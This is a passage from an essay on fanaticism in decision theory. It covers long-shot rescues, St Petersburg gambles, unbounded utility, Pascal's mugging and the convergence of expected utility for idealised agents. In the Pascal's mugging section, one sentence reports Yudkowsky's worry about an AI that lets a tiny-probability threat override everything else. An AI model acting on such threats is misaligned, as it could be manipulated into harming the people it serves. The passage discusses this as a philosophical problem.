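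Then suppose the captain finds the address book. The number of people each voyage would save in calm or stormy weather is the same as before, and it shouldn't matter who they are. So it is still better to sail to the large island.

In general, if n people are on the small island, m are on the large one, and the captain has a chance p of reaching the large one, each person's chance of survival is

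- n / (n + m) if the captain sails to the small island
- pm / (n + m) if the captain sails to the large island.

The large island is better whenever pm is greater than n. However small p is, the large island is better if its population is large enough. If the 1% option were a rescue of this kind, choosing it over the safe option would raise each of the 1,001 people's chance of survival from 1 in 1,001 to 10 in 1,001.

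Besides transitivity, Kowalczyk's premises are these:

- Greater chance: a rescue is better if it gives every affected person a greater probability of survival.
- Impartiality: saving some number of people is as good as saving the same number of others.
- Statewise indifference: two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every possible state of the world.

None of the premises requires anyone to trade a sure good for a tiny chance of a greater one in their own life. Someone who ignores very small probabilities can still prefer a greater chance of survival to a smaller one. The premises are also compatible with giving absolute priority to the worst off, so the argument doesn't presuppose utilitarianism.

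A moderate who accepts the other premises has to reject the one about greater chances. Suppose a trillion people are on the large island, one person is on the small island, and the captain has a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the large one. With the address book lost, a moderate captain who sails to the small island makes every person about a thousand times less likely to survive than if the ship headed for the large one. The captain can defend this only by giving more weight to how many people the voyage will probably save than to what is best for each of them.

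The argument doesn't extend straightforwardly to the original one-in-a-billion option, because that option counts future people. Kowalczyk's premise about greater chances concerns people who will either live or die, but many of these future people would never exist if the attempt failed. His conclusion is also about which rescue is better, and he allows that a similar argument about what the captain ought to do may be weaker.

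Infinite cases also cause a problem here. Kowalczyk imagines an endless row of people in danger and two ways of helping. One way guarantees that the first person survives, while the other gives that person no chance. Everyone else is twice as likely to survive under the first way as under the second. Yet each way has a 1/3 probability of saving one person, 2/9 of saving two, 4/27 of saving four, and so on. The greater-chance premise implies that the first way is better, but the other premises imply that the two are equally good.

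Kowalczyk compares this to Galileo's puzzle about counting. We can pair every whole number with its square, which suggests that there are as many squares as whole numbers, although the squares are only some of the whole numbers. These two ways of comparing sizes agree for finite collections but conflict for infinite ones. Kowalczyk suggests that there may likewise be no fact about which of his premises fails in infinite cases. Fanaticism about rescues would be true whichever one we restrict. This is a better reason for the restriction than wanting to save the argument, but it requires accepting that some questions about what is better have no answer.

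### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* starts from the opposite presumption. In his main case, a donor can either save 1,000 people for certain or fund research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has the same expected value as creating a billion happy lives for certain, but Barrett thinks it is so plainly the wrong choice that only an extremely strong argument could justify it. He tries to show that no such argument exists. He claims that some arguments for fanaticism count against only particular moderate theories, and that others raise problems fanatics also face. Russell's results about Separability and Negative Reflection fit the second claim well.

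Barrett is most attracted to difference-making discounting. On this theory, the chooser compares each option with what would happen anyway, and ignores tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference except to break ties. This gives a sensible answer about the distant galaxy. The n lives that would exist anyway don't affect the comparison, so the chooser considers only what B and C add, and prefers C.

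But she prefers B if nobody would exist without her help and her threshold for ignoring probabilities lies between p and p + q. She then ignores the chance of C's larger number of lives, but not the chance of B's smaller number. Each option leads to the same total numbers of lives with the same probabilities as before, and only the share that depends on her has changed. Barrett's favoured theory therefore conflicts with the idea that a ranking of prospects should depend only on the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

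## The case against long shots

Barrett's presumption against fanaticism rests on how absurd some long shots look. Tarsney's gamble looks more absurd than most, since it risks instant annihilation for a one-in-a-googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of improving on an already very good future. But intuitions about such cases may be poor evidence. The jurors in Wilkinson's example had trouble with small probabilities, and Beckstead and Thomas add that enormous goods are hard to comprehend. They also note that anyone offered such a gamble in real life would wonder whether her evidence was reliable, whether someone was tricking her, or whether she was hallucinating. Those worries may affect how we react to the example, even though they are irrelevant when the odds are stipulated.

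But the case for long shots also relies on intuitions about enormous goods. The devil's trades look attractive only because ten times as many years seem so much better, even when the number of years already has thousands of digits. If we can't trust that judgement, the argument from those trades is weaker too. Tarsney thinks the intuition against fanaticism at least puts the burden of proof on fanatics, who can't meet it just by claiming that expected value reasoning is obviously right.

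Tarsney also describes a case that involves no tiny probabilities. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two spacecraft that might carry a few survivors to another star. The first design works only if one theory of physics is true, the second only if a rival theory is, and the theories are equally likely. The universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations if the first theory is true, but we are probably alone if the second is. Tarsney finds it reasonable to prefer the second design, even at some extra cost, because it makes a universe without intelligent life much less likely. He thinks a similar concern for reaching a good enough outcome underlies the intuition against fanaticism.

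That may explain the intuition, but it doesn't justify it. The chooser who averages square roots is a fanatic, and she would also pick the second design, because survivors add more to her utility in an empty universe than in a crowded one. The more serious argument against fanaticism comes from a three-century-old gambling puzzle.

### The St Petersburg gamble

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli, a cousin of Daniel, introduced the puzzle in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. With lives in place of dollars, the prizes and odds match those of Russell's lottery W, so

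expected value = ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Anyone who maximises expected value should therefore give up any finite number of certain rescues for this gamble. Yet the gamble has a three-in-four chance of saving four people or fewer, and only a 1-in-512 chance of saving a thousand or more. If there were only a trillion people to save, its expected value would be about 41 lives.

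Daniel Bernoulli's remedy, a utility function on which each extra life adds less than the one before, works only for these prizes. If a chooser's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, she finds the gamble about as good as saving six people for certain. But if the prizes are 4ⁿ lives rather than 2ⁿ, their square roots are 2ⁿ, and her expected utility is infinite again. Whenever utility has no upper bound, some list of prizes makes expected utility infinite. Beckstead and Thomas trace this point back at least to Karl Menger in 1934.

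An infinite expected value is also useless for comparisons. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's Petrograd gamble is the St Petersburg gamble with one extra unit of utility, here one extra life, however the coin lands. It must be better, although the expected value of both is infinite. We can explain why it is better without calculating any averages, by using principles of dominance:

- Outcome-outcome dominance: if A's outcome would be at least as good as B's whatever happened, then A is at least as good as B. For example, A might save five people on heads and three on tails, while B saves four on heads and three on tails.
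- Prospect-outcome dominance: if prospect A is better than each possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. Someone who would rather have an even chance of saving 100 people than save either 30 or 40 for certain should also prefer that chance to a gamble that saves either 30 or 40.
- Stochastic dominance: as in the Indology Objection, A is better if its chance of reaching each level of value is never lower than B's and sometimes higher. For example, A might save one person on heads and three on tails, while B saves two on heads and one on tails. B does better on heads, but both are certain to save at least one person, both have an even chance of saving at least two, and only A can save three.

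Russell derives stochastic dominance from two simpler ideas. The first is that prospects that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities are equally good. The second is that a prospect that is sure to turn out better is better. In the last example, we can swap B's outcomes for heads and tails without changing any probability, and A then does at least as well as B however the coin lands. Russell doubts that comparing prospects would have any point if the second idea were false, since we want better prospects only because we want better outcomes.

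Stochastic dominance is more controversial when some outcomes are incomparable, like the hike and the one-person show. Francis and Gustafsson defend it even in such cases in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. The dispute doesn't affect the St Petersburg gamble, whose outcomes differ only in the number of people saved.

The St Petersburg gamble violates prospect-outcome dominance. It is better than each of its own outcomes, so the principle would imply that it is better than itself. Someone who has played and saved 1,024 people would, if she could, trade that result for another round. She would trade any other result too, so if she could always play again, she would never keep a result.

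### The same gamble from fanaticism

So far the puzzle depends on averaging values or utilities, and a fanatic might refuse to do either. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism by itself is enough to construct a gamble of the same kind:

1. Start with any good x₀, such as saving one life.
2. By fanaticism, there is a good x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure.
3. By fanaticism again, there is a good x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, then an x₃ such that a 1/8 chance of x₃ is better than x₂ for sure, and so on without end.
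4. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the prize is xₙ.

For someone who maximises expected lives saved, the smallest prizes that work are these:

| Toss of first heads | Probability | Lives saved | Certain rescue that this chance beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 105 | 13 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1,681 | 105 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 53,793 | 1,681 |

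The last two columns show why the gamble is better than each of its outcomes. In one outcome, 105 people live. The gamble has a 1/16 chance of saving 1,681 people and saves someone in every other case, so by outcome-outcome dominance it is at least as good as a 1/16 chance of saving 1,681 and otherwise saving no one. That chance is better than saving 105 for certain, so by transitivity the gamble is too. The next row supports the same argument for the outcome in which 1,681 live, and because the table never ends, the argument applies to every outcome.

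A fanatic therefore has to give up transitivity, outcome-outcome dominance or prospect-outcome dominance. Beckstead and Thomas find both dominance principles compelling, especially the first, and consider the conflict a serious objection to fanaticism. A chooser whose utility has a ceiling avoids the conflict, because the utility of her prizes soon gets too close to the ceiling for step 3 to continue.

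But this conflict arises only when the gamble has infinitely many possible prizes. If the table stopped at the fifth row, with 53,793 lives as the prize for every longer run of tails, the gamble would be worse than saving 53,793 people for certain. Fanatics can keep prospect-outcome dominance for every gamble with finitely many outcomes.

### Tarsney's two coins

Tarsney argues that a fanatic can also end up choosing something plainly worse than she could have had. She has to pick one of two tickets whose prizes depend on a blue coin. Both use the list of prizes above, but one is more generous because it starts further down the list. But if she picks the more generous ticket, she can swap it for a gamble on a separate green coin after she sees how the blue coin landed.

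| Toss of first heads | Plain ticket (blue coin) | Generous ticket (blue coin) | Green gamble (green coin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 105 | 3 |
| 2 | 105 | 1,681 | 13 |
| 3 | 1,681 | 53,793 | 105 |

If she takes the generous ticket, she will want to swap it for the green gamble whatever happens, because the green gamble is better than any single prize on the list. She can foresee this, so taking the generous ticket amounts to taking the green gamble. She therefore takes the plain ticket, which stochastically dominates the green gamble. But if she had taken the generous ticket and kept it, she would have saved more people however the blue coin landed.

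The argument assumes stochastic dominance, transitivity, and three principles about series of choices. At the last choice, a rational person takes the option she prefers. At earlier choices, she treats any later choices she can predict as fixed. If she knows the whole situation and trusts herself to remain rational, she never starts a plan that another available plan dominates. If all five assumptions are true, fanatical preferences are irrational.

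She might try to protect herself by resolving in advance to keep the blue result, but Tarsney doubts that such a resolution has any authority. Sticking to a plan makes sense when the temptation to abandon it comes from weakness of will, but after the blue coin lands, her wish to swap comes from her own considered preferences.

He thinks a fanatic does better to reject the last principle. When a decision has infinitely many branches, rationality may not require that a person never lose out in this way. Tarsney would be open to this reply if he found the arguments for fanaticism convincing. His two-coin example is therefore a further reason to reject fanaticism, but a strong enough argument for fanaticism could outweigh it.

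Showing that fanatical preferences are irrational doesn't show that a rational person must prefer the safe bet, because she might not rank the two at all. Tarsney rules this out with the completeness axiom. If she isn't a fanatic, there are a sure good and a probability p such that she doesn't prefer a chance p of any prize, however great, to the sure good. By completeness, she likes the sure good at least as much as the gamble. Lowering the probability below p makes the gamble worse, by stochastic dominance, so she must then strictly prefer the sure good.

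Completeness is a much more doubtful premise than transitivity or stochastic dominance, as the hike and the one-person show suggest. Tarsney's conclusion is permissivist. He thinks rationality allows both fairly fanatical and fairly cautious attitudes, and rules out only the most sweeping versions of each.

### Any chance of an infinite good

Fanaticism, as defined here, concerns finite goods, but Beckstead and Thomas prove that it leads to what they call infinity obsession, the view that any positive probability of an infinite good is better than a guarantee of any finite good. Blaise Pascal reasoned this way in his famous wager, arguing that even a small chance of eternal life in heaven outweighs everything a person could gain on Earth.

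For any probability p and any finite good x, fanaticism implies that there is a finite good y such that a chance p of y is better than x for sure. An infinite good is better than y, so by outcome-outcome dominance, a chance p of an infinite good is at least as good as a chance p of y. By transitivity, a chance p of an infinite good is better than x for sure.

Infinity obsession is more extreme than fanaticism. A fanatic who maximises expected value prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people to saving one person for certain, but she changes her mind if the chance falls to one in 10¹⁵. If the long shot offered an infinite good, she would prefer it at any probability above zero.

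Beckstead and Thomas show that she must also put any increase in the chance of an infinite good ahead of every finite good, if we add the premise that an option is better overall when it ties in some cases and is better in the rest. Suppose one option gives a 10% chance of an infinite good and otherwise saves a trillion people, while a second gives a 10.0001% chance and otherwise saves nobody. Assume that whenever the first option would bring about the infinite good, the second would too. In those cases they are equally good. In the remaining cases, the choice is between saving a trillion people and a tiny chance of an infinite good, and she prefers the tiny chance. She must therefore choose the second option, giving up a 90% chance of saving a trillion people.

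This could matter in practice. Current cosmology doesn't rule out infinite goods, and it is hard to claim that our actions have exactly no effect on their probability. Someone with this obsession might pour everything into raising that probability, or be unable to decide anything because she can't tell which of her actions would raise it. (Whether such tiny probabilities deserve trust in the first place, as in the puzzle of Pascal's mugging, is a separate problem.)

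The conclusions may be less strange than they look. If an infinite good is possible, a flourishing civilisation in the far future has the best chance of achieving it, so helping humanity survive and prosper might be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite goods. But the reasons for ordinary choices would still change. The main reason not to smoke would be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value, and the awfulness of lung cancer would hardly matter.

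The policies would also eventually diverge. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite goods are impossible. They could use their resources to build a finite utopia. But if they were obsessed with infinity, they would probably use nearly all of them to search for an infinite good, even as they became more certain that they would never find one.

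### What defenders of unbounded utility give up

Fanatics face this problem even if infinite goods are impossible. Beckstead and Thomas argue that they will also tend to prefer any chance of a generalised St Petersburg gamble, in which every prize is finite, to any guaranteed finite good. This preference violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which implies that some chance of the gamble, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good as saving one life. Fanatics would consider any chance of the gamble better.

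Goodsell's dissertation, *Unbounded Utility* (2023), describes two ways to avoid such trouble. One is to put a limit on utility, as the statistician Leonard Savage did. The other, which von Neumann and Morgenstern took, is to let utility grow without limit across outcomes but exclude any single gamble whose prizes have no upper limit. Fanatics can accept the second restriction, but it seems arbitrary, because a coin and a rule for the prizes are enough to describe such a gamble. A person might even face one without a coin, depending on how her probabilities are spread over the possible sizes of the future.

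Goodsell rejects both restrictions. In *Decision theory unbound* (2024), he argues that unbounded utility is compatible with an attractive decision theory that keeps as much of the orthodox theory as it can. He has to drop the countable version of the Sure Thing Principle, which applies to questions with infinitely many possible answers. On this version, if one prospect is better than another given each answer to such a question, it is better overall.

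The countable principle must be rejected because it leads to a contradiction when applied to two independent copies of the generalised gamble, A and B. Gamble B is better than any particular result of A, so the principle implies that B is better than A. By the same reasoning, A is better than B. The finite version of the principle doesn't lead to this contradiction. Suppose we divide A's results into two cases, according to whether it saved more than a thousand people. If it did, A is still a gamble with endlessly many possible prizes, and B needn't be better than that gamble.

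Anyone who accepts fanaticism, transitivity and outcome-outcome dominance must also reject prospect-outcome dominance for gambles of this kind. She would exchange any result of A for B, yet before she learns A's result she has no reason to prefer B to A. This is odd, but if A and B give the same prizes with the same probabilities, preferring one would be odder.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *utility need not be bounded*, instead revises Savage's axioms. It attributes his conclusion that utility is bounded to the way his axioms treat infinite games. The revised axioms allow every preference ranking that the originals allow, as well as rankings with unbounded utility, so under them arguments from St Petersburg gambles no longer show that utility must be bounded.

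Proofs of consistency are useful here because Russell's results show how easily plausible principles contradict each other once gambles have infinitely many outcomes. Goodsell proves that his theories are consistent, but he expects any developed theory of unbounded utility to have some counterintuitive consequences, as reasoning about the infinite generally does. The devil's tickets and the raffle raise a different difficulty for people who put a ceiling on utility, because those cases involve only finitely many outcomes.

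## Whether a tiny probability can be trusted

The odds of the devil's tickets are not in dispute, but in real decisions someone has to estimate the odds of a long shot, and the estimate may be unreliable. Pascal's mugging is the best-known illustration of this problem.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to come back tomorrow with more. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the man is honest, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres and so trusts the larger promise much less.

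The mugger then claims to have magic powers. He asks how likely it is that he would deliver on any promise he might make tonight, however generous, and Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Only now does the mugger name the reward, which is 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. Pascal values his 10 livres at one happy day, and he values happy days in proportion to their number. His expected gain is therefore

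10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days,

and he hands over the wallet. A lower probability wouldn't have saved him, because the mugger could have named a bigger reward. Nor does it help to have doubts about infinite value, since every number in the story is finite.

The name comes from an earlier blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. The number 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would calculate the probability that such a threat is real instead of dismissing the stranger, and then let that probability override everything else.

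According to the LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, an agent can defeat Yudkowsky's stranger, who makes a threat, by committing in advance to ignore all blackmail. This policy doesn't apply to Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward as part of a trade.

*Notes on Pascal's mugging* (Branwen, 2009) splits the puzzle into two problems. One is how to act on a low probability of a high payoff, the subject of the dispute over fanaticism. The other is whether the agent made a mistake in arriving at the probability. If Pascal should never have said "one in 10 quadrillion", he can refuse to hand over his wallet without giving up expected value theory.

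### Probabilities that shrink with the payoff

Pascal at first trusts bigger promises less, and Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger doesn't object to this. Pascal goes wrong when he agrees to a single probability for every promise. A liar, unlike an honest man, can promise more than he is able to pay, so a larger number should make us more suspicious.

Say that if the mugger promises N happy days, the chance that he delivers them is 1/(1,000N).

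| Days promised | Chance of delivery | Expected days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a thousand | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | one in a million | 0.001 |
| 10¹⁸ | one in 10²¹ | 0.001 |

Suppose the mugger promises Pascal N days of life in exchange for a wallet worth one day to him, and the probability that he delivers is 1/(1,000N). The offer is then worth a thousandth of a day however much the mugger promises, and Pascal should keep his wallet. But the probability has to fall at least in proportion to the promise. If it were 1/(1,000√N), any promise of more than a million days would be worth taking.

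When someone promises money, the chance that they will deliver should clearly fall quickly as the amount grows. This is less clear when they promise to use magic, because someone who can conjure up 10¹⁸ days of life is presumably more than half as likely to conjure up twice that number.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for the 1/N rule that doesn't depend on the mugger's honesty. If one person decides the fate of N others, only one person in N + 1 is in that position, so anyone should start out thinking she is very unlikely to be that person. The encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging* calls this a "leverage penalty". The argument fits Yudkowsky's version better than Bostrom's, because in Bostrom's all the extra days go to Pascal himself.

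Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make us dismiss claims we ought to take seriously. Evidence can overcome the penalty when the number of people at stake is moderately large. If an astronomer seems to be the only person able to save a trillion future people, the penalty sets the initial probability that she is at about one in a trillion. Forty independent observations, each twice as likely if she is in that position, would raise it to roughly even odds. But no evidence she could gather in a lifetime would do the same for a claim about saving 3↑↑↑↑3 people, even if the stranger performed miracles in front of her.

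A 1/N rule also fails against an open-ended offer. Let the mugger promise as many days as his powers allow, and let the chance that they extend to at least N days be 1/(1,000N). The expected number of days is then

(1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …) / 1,000,

which grows without limit. It grows very slowly, and if Pascal knew that the powers stopped somewhere below 10⁴³⁴ days, he should still refuse. Without such a limit the offer has infinite expected value, like the St Petersburg gamble. If the chance fell as 1/N² instead, the whole sum would stay below 0.002 days.

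### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue along these lines. Their Pascal puts the chance of receiving x days, if the mugger promises x, at

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)),

so no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2ˣ. This makes the whole deal worth only a few billionths of a day.

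Then the mugger's boss appears. Whenever the mugger would promise x days, she has arranged for 2ˣ of his colleagues to silently promise the same. The factor 2ˣ cancels the 1/2ˣ, so every large x now adds almost a millionth of a day, and the sum is infinite. Pascal gives this story only a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance, but an infinite sum divided by 10¹⁸ is still infinite. He could make the sum tiny again by switching to a probability that falls exponentially, but his only reason for choosing that function would be that it lets him keep his wallet.

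In their own solution, Hiller and Hasan consider what might happen if Pascal refuses. Some other visitor might give him the same 1,000 quadrillion days precisely because he kept his wallet. For every far-fetched reward for paying, Pascal has as much reason to expect an equal reward for refusing, so the two sets of rewards cancel out. The mugger misleads him by drawing attention only to the rewards for paying. Hiller and Hasan model this reply on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's original wager, according to which for every god who rewards belief there could be another who rewards disbelief.

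Yudkowsky had already considered this kind of reply and objected that finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. If paying makes a gift of 10⁴⁰ days more likely by one part in 10³⁰, that difference is worth ten billion days.

Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to think the difference favours paying. Someone with such enormous powers would be unlikely to need his wallet, so the request is evidence that the mugger doesn't have them. This is convincing in the mugger's case. But lacking a reason to think that one side is larger doesn't give Pascal a reason to think they are equal. If he can't tell, he doesn't know which choice has the higher expected value.

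Hiller and Hasan accept that the reply also has a limited scope. A drive to work has a small chance of making climate change worse and a smaller chance of making things better. These chances don't cancel out, so the driver has to count the difference, however small.

### The optimizer's curse

An estimate can also be too high without anyone lying. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that if we choose the option with the highest estimated value, we should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate on its own is as likely to be too low as too high. This happens because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value we overestimated.

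The entry *Optimizer's curse* on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes Smith and Winkler's illustration, in which three options are all worth 0 and the error in each estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who relies on it will be disappointed by that amount on average. In a later correction to their figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values get further apart.

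In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that picking the option with the highest estimate needn't be a bad choice. In the illustration, no other option would have been better. But when some estimates are much rougher than others, picking the highest can also lead to the wrong choice.

The usual remedy is to pull each estimate towards what we would have expected without it, and to pull rougher estimates further. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) describes a beer-rating website that does this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three 5-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

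GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, applies the same idea to good deeds. Let the value of actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let an estimate of x have a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. Bayes' rule then gives

adjusted value = x / (1 + s²).

A well-studied programme with an estimate of 2 and an error of 0.5 has an adjusted value of 1.6. A speculative one with an estimate of 10 and an error of 5 falls to 0.38, so the adjustment reverses their order.

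For Pascal's mugging, GiveWell assumes that the error, s, is as large as the claim, x. The adjusted value is then x / (x² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the mugger's case gets weaker the more he promises.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Under a normal distribution, an action has less than one chance in 10²³ of being ten standard deviations better than average, which nearly rules out extraordinary opportunities before anyone looks at the evidence. GiveWell notes that one can apply the method to the logarithm of value instead. If the prior and the error then both have a standard deviation of 1, a claim of x shrinks only to about √x. A claim of a million counts for about a thousand and a claim of a trillion for about a million, so the mugger gains by promising more.

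So the calculation is a good reason to prefer well-supported estimates to rough ones of similar size, but a much weaker reason to think that no promised benefit could be large enough to outweigh a tiny probability.

### When the model is wrong

Rough estimates of value tend to be too high when they are the best of many. Very small probabilities have a different problem, which usually makes them too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

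P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

They suppose that the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening if it is. This gives

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times what the report calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

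Assuming that only one argument in a thousand is flawed may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. Yet physicists sometimes quote probabilities far below one in a billion. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic risks. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would make an undetected flaw less dangerous, but it couldn't justify a figure that small.

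The formula also applies to lucky outcomes, where it weakens the case for long shots less than one might expect. The one-in-a-billion option has an expected value of 1,000 lives. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the reasoning behind its odds is wrong, and the option is useless in that case, its expected value falls only to 999. The safe option would have the higher expected value only if the chance of error were above 99.9%. If the option had some real chance of working even when the reasoning is wrong, its expected value could go up.

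Model error is also a problem for the 1/N rule. The rule gives a promise of 10⁴⁰ days a probability of 10⁻⁴³. But Pascal might think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the rule is wrong, and a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger will deliver if it is. The probability of delivery is then at least 10⁻²⁴, and the promise has an expected value of at least 10¹⁶ days. To justify refusing, Pascal needs the chance of delivery to keep falling as N grows, even assuming that his rule is wrong.

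### An agent that considers every program

De Blanc proved that a certain kind of ideal reasoner has this problem even without a mugger. The reasoner follows Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the world and halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length.

A slightly longer program can produce a vastly larger number, so the payoff can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. If 20 more bits turn 10¹⁰ into 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, the probability falls by a factor of about a million, while the payoff goes from ten billion to a 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

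De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, turns this into a theorem. If an agent gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, and these probabilities don't shrink too fast, then a computable utility function gives it well-defined expected utilities if and only if the function is bounded. The condition on shrinking is that some computable function, always positive, stays below the probabilities. The proof runs roughly as follows:

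1. List all programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before halting. B is a relative of the "Busy Beaver" numbers, and no computable function stays above it for good.
2. For each program that outputs a number, construct a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has observed so far and then delivers at least that much utility. This is possible because utility is unbounded.
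3. The probability p of each such hypothesis is above a computable limit, so 1/p can't grow faster than some computable function of the hypothesis's place in the list.
4. B overtakes that function infinitely often. So infinitely many hypotheses have a utility of at least 1/p, and each contributes at least 1 to the size of the sum.

A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more doesn't converge to a finite value. More evidence doesn't help, because step 2 already uses only hypotheses that fit the evidence.

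In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and compares whole policies. If the agent's utility is unbounded above in a way that a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. The agent then can't use expected utility to choose between paying the mugger and walking away, or between any other options.

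De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The agent could care about something other than its own perceptions, have a utility function that no program can compute, or consider fewer hypotheses. The simplest way, he suggests, is to give it a bounded utility function. A prior that shrinks with the payoff could also work, but only by violating the theorem's condition on how fast the prior can shrink, because the probability of some hypotheses would have to fall faster than any computable function of their place in the list.

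*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) fits this pattern. It studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a prior of this sort, and proves that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. In this setting, a continuous utility function over the agent's possible histories is always bounded, because the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step.

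The theorem is about an agent that nobody could build, because Solomonoff's prior is not computable. Humans consider far fewer hypotheses. But a person with unbounded utility who wants to avoid the problem still has to exclude some possibilities or assign them extraordinarily low probabilities, and the fact that they would ruin the calculation is not evidence against them.

### Long shots with well-founded odds

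In Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, two strangers ask for your pocket change. One promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. The other, a warlord withholding medicine from millions of children, will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the first and pay the second, even if the two offers had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it fits what we know about weather, whereas the magic would require us to abandon our best understanding of the world.

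None of the evidential replies helps much against the warlord's offer. The chance of snow doesn't depend on how many children need the medicine, and weather records support the estimate. There is also no equally likely snowfall that would bring people a reward for keeping their change.

Many real long shots are more like the snow than the magic. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* gives voting as an example. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, yet few people think voters have been swindled. Asteroid detection is similar, since it would be strange to think looking for asteroids is as likely to cause an impact as to prevent one.

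Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces the wizard with a man in a pub who wants a free pint. The argument for buying him one relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and on realistic, though minute, chances that everyday actions will affect that future. Hiller and Hasan reply that at least some of these chances cancel out. That seems right for buying a stranger a drink, but less so for a career spent trying to prevent nuclear war.

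There may be a limit to how small a well-founded probability can be. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal remarks that if he tossed fifty heads in a row, he would worry that he was mad or living in a faulty simulation. The chance of that is about one in 10¹⁵, which is still far higher than the chance of winning with the devil's last ticket. One in a billion is less extreme, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads thirty times in a row, and anyone can test whether a coin is fair. If a trillion lives depended on those thirty tosses, distrust of the odds would not be a reason to choose the safe option.

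## Bounded utility and aversion to risk

If the odds are sound, a person who turns down the one-in-a-billion option must reject the way expected value theory combines odds and lives. She might think that saving more people adds little utility once she has saved enough, or that an unlikely gain counts for less than its size times its probability.

A utility function with a ceiling expresses the thought about growth. One example is

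u(n) = n / (n + 1,000,000),

where n is the number of lives saved. This is the earlier function with a ceiling of 1, except that a million lives rather than a thousand take it halfway. The expected utilities of the three options are now:

- safe option: 1 / 1,000,001 ≈ 10⁻⁶
- 1% option: 0.01 × 1,000 / 1,001,000 ≈ 10⁻⁵
- one-in-a-billion option: 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² / (10¹² + 10⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁹

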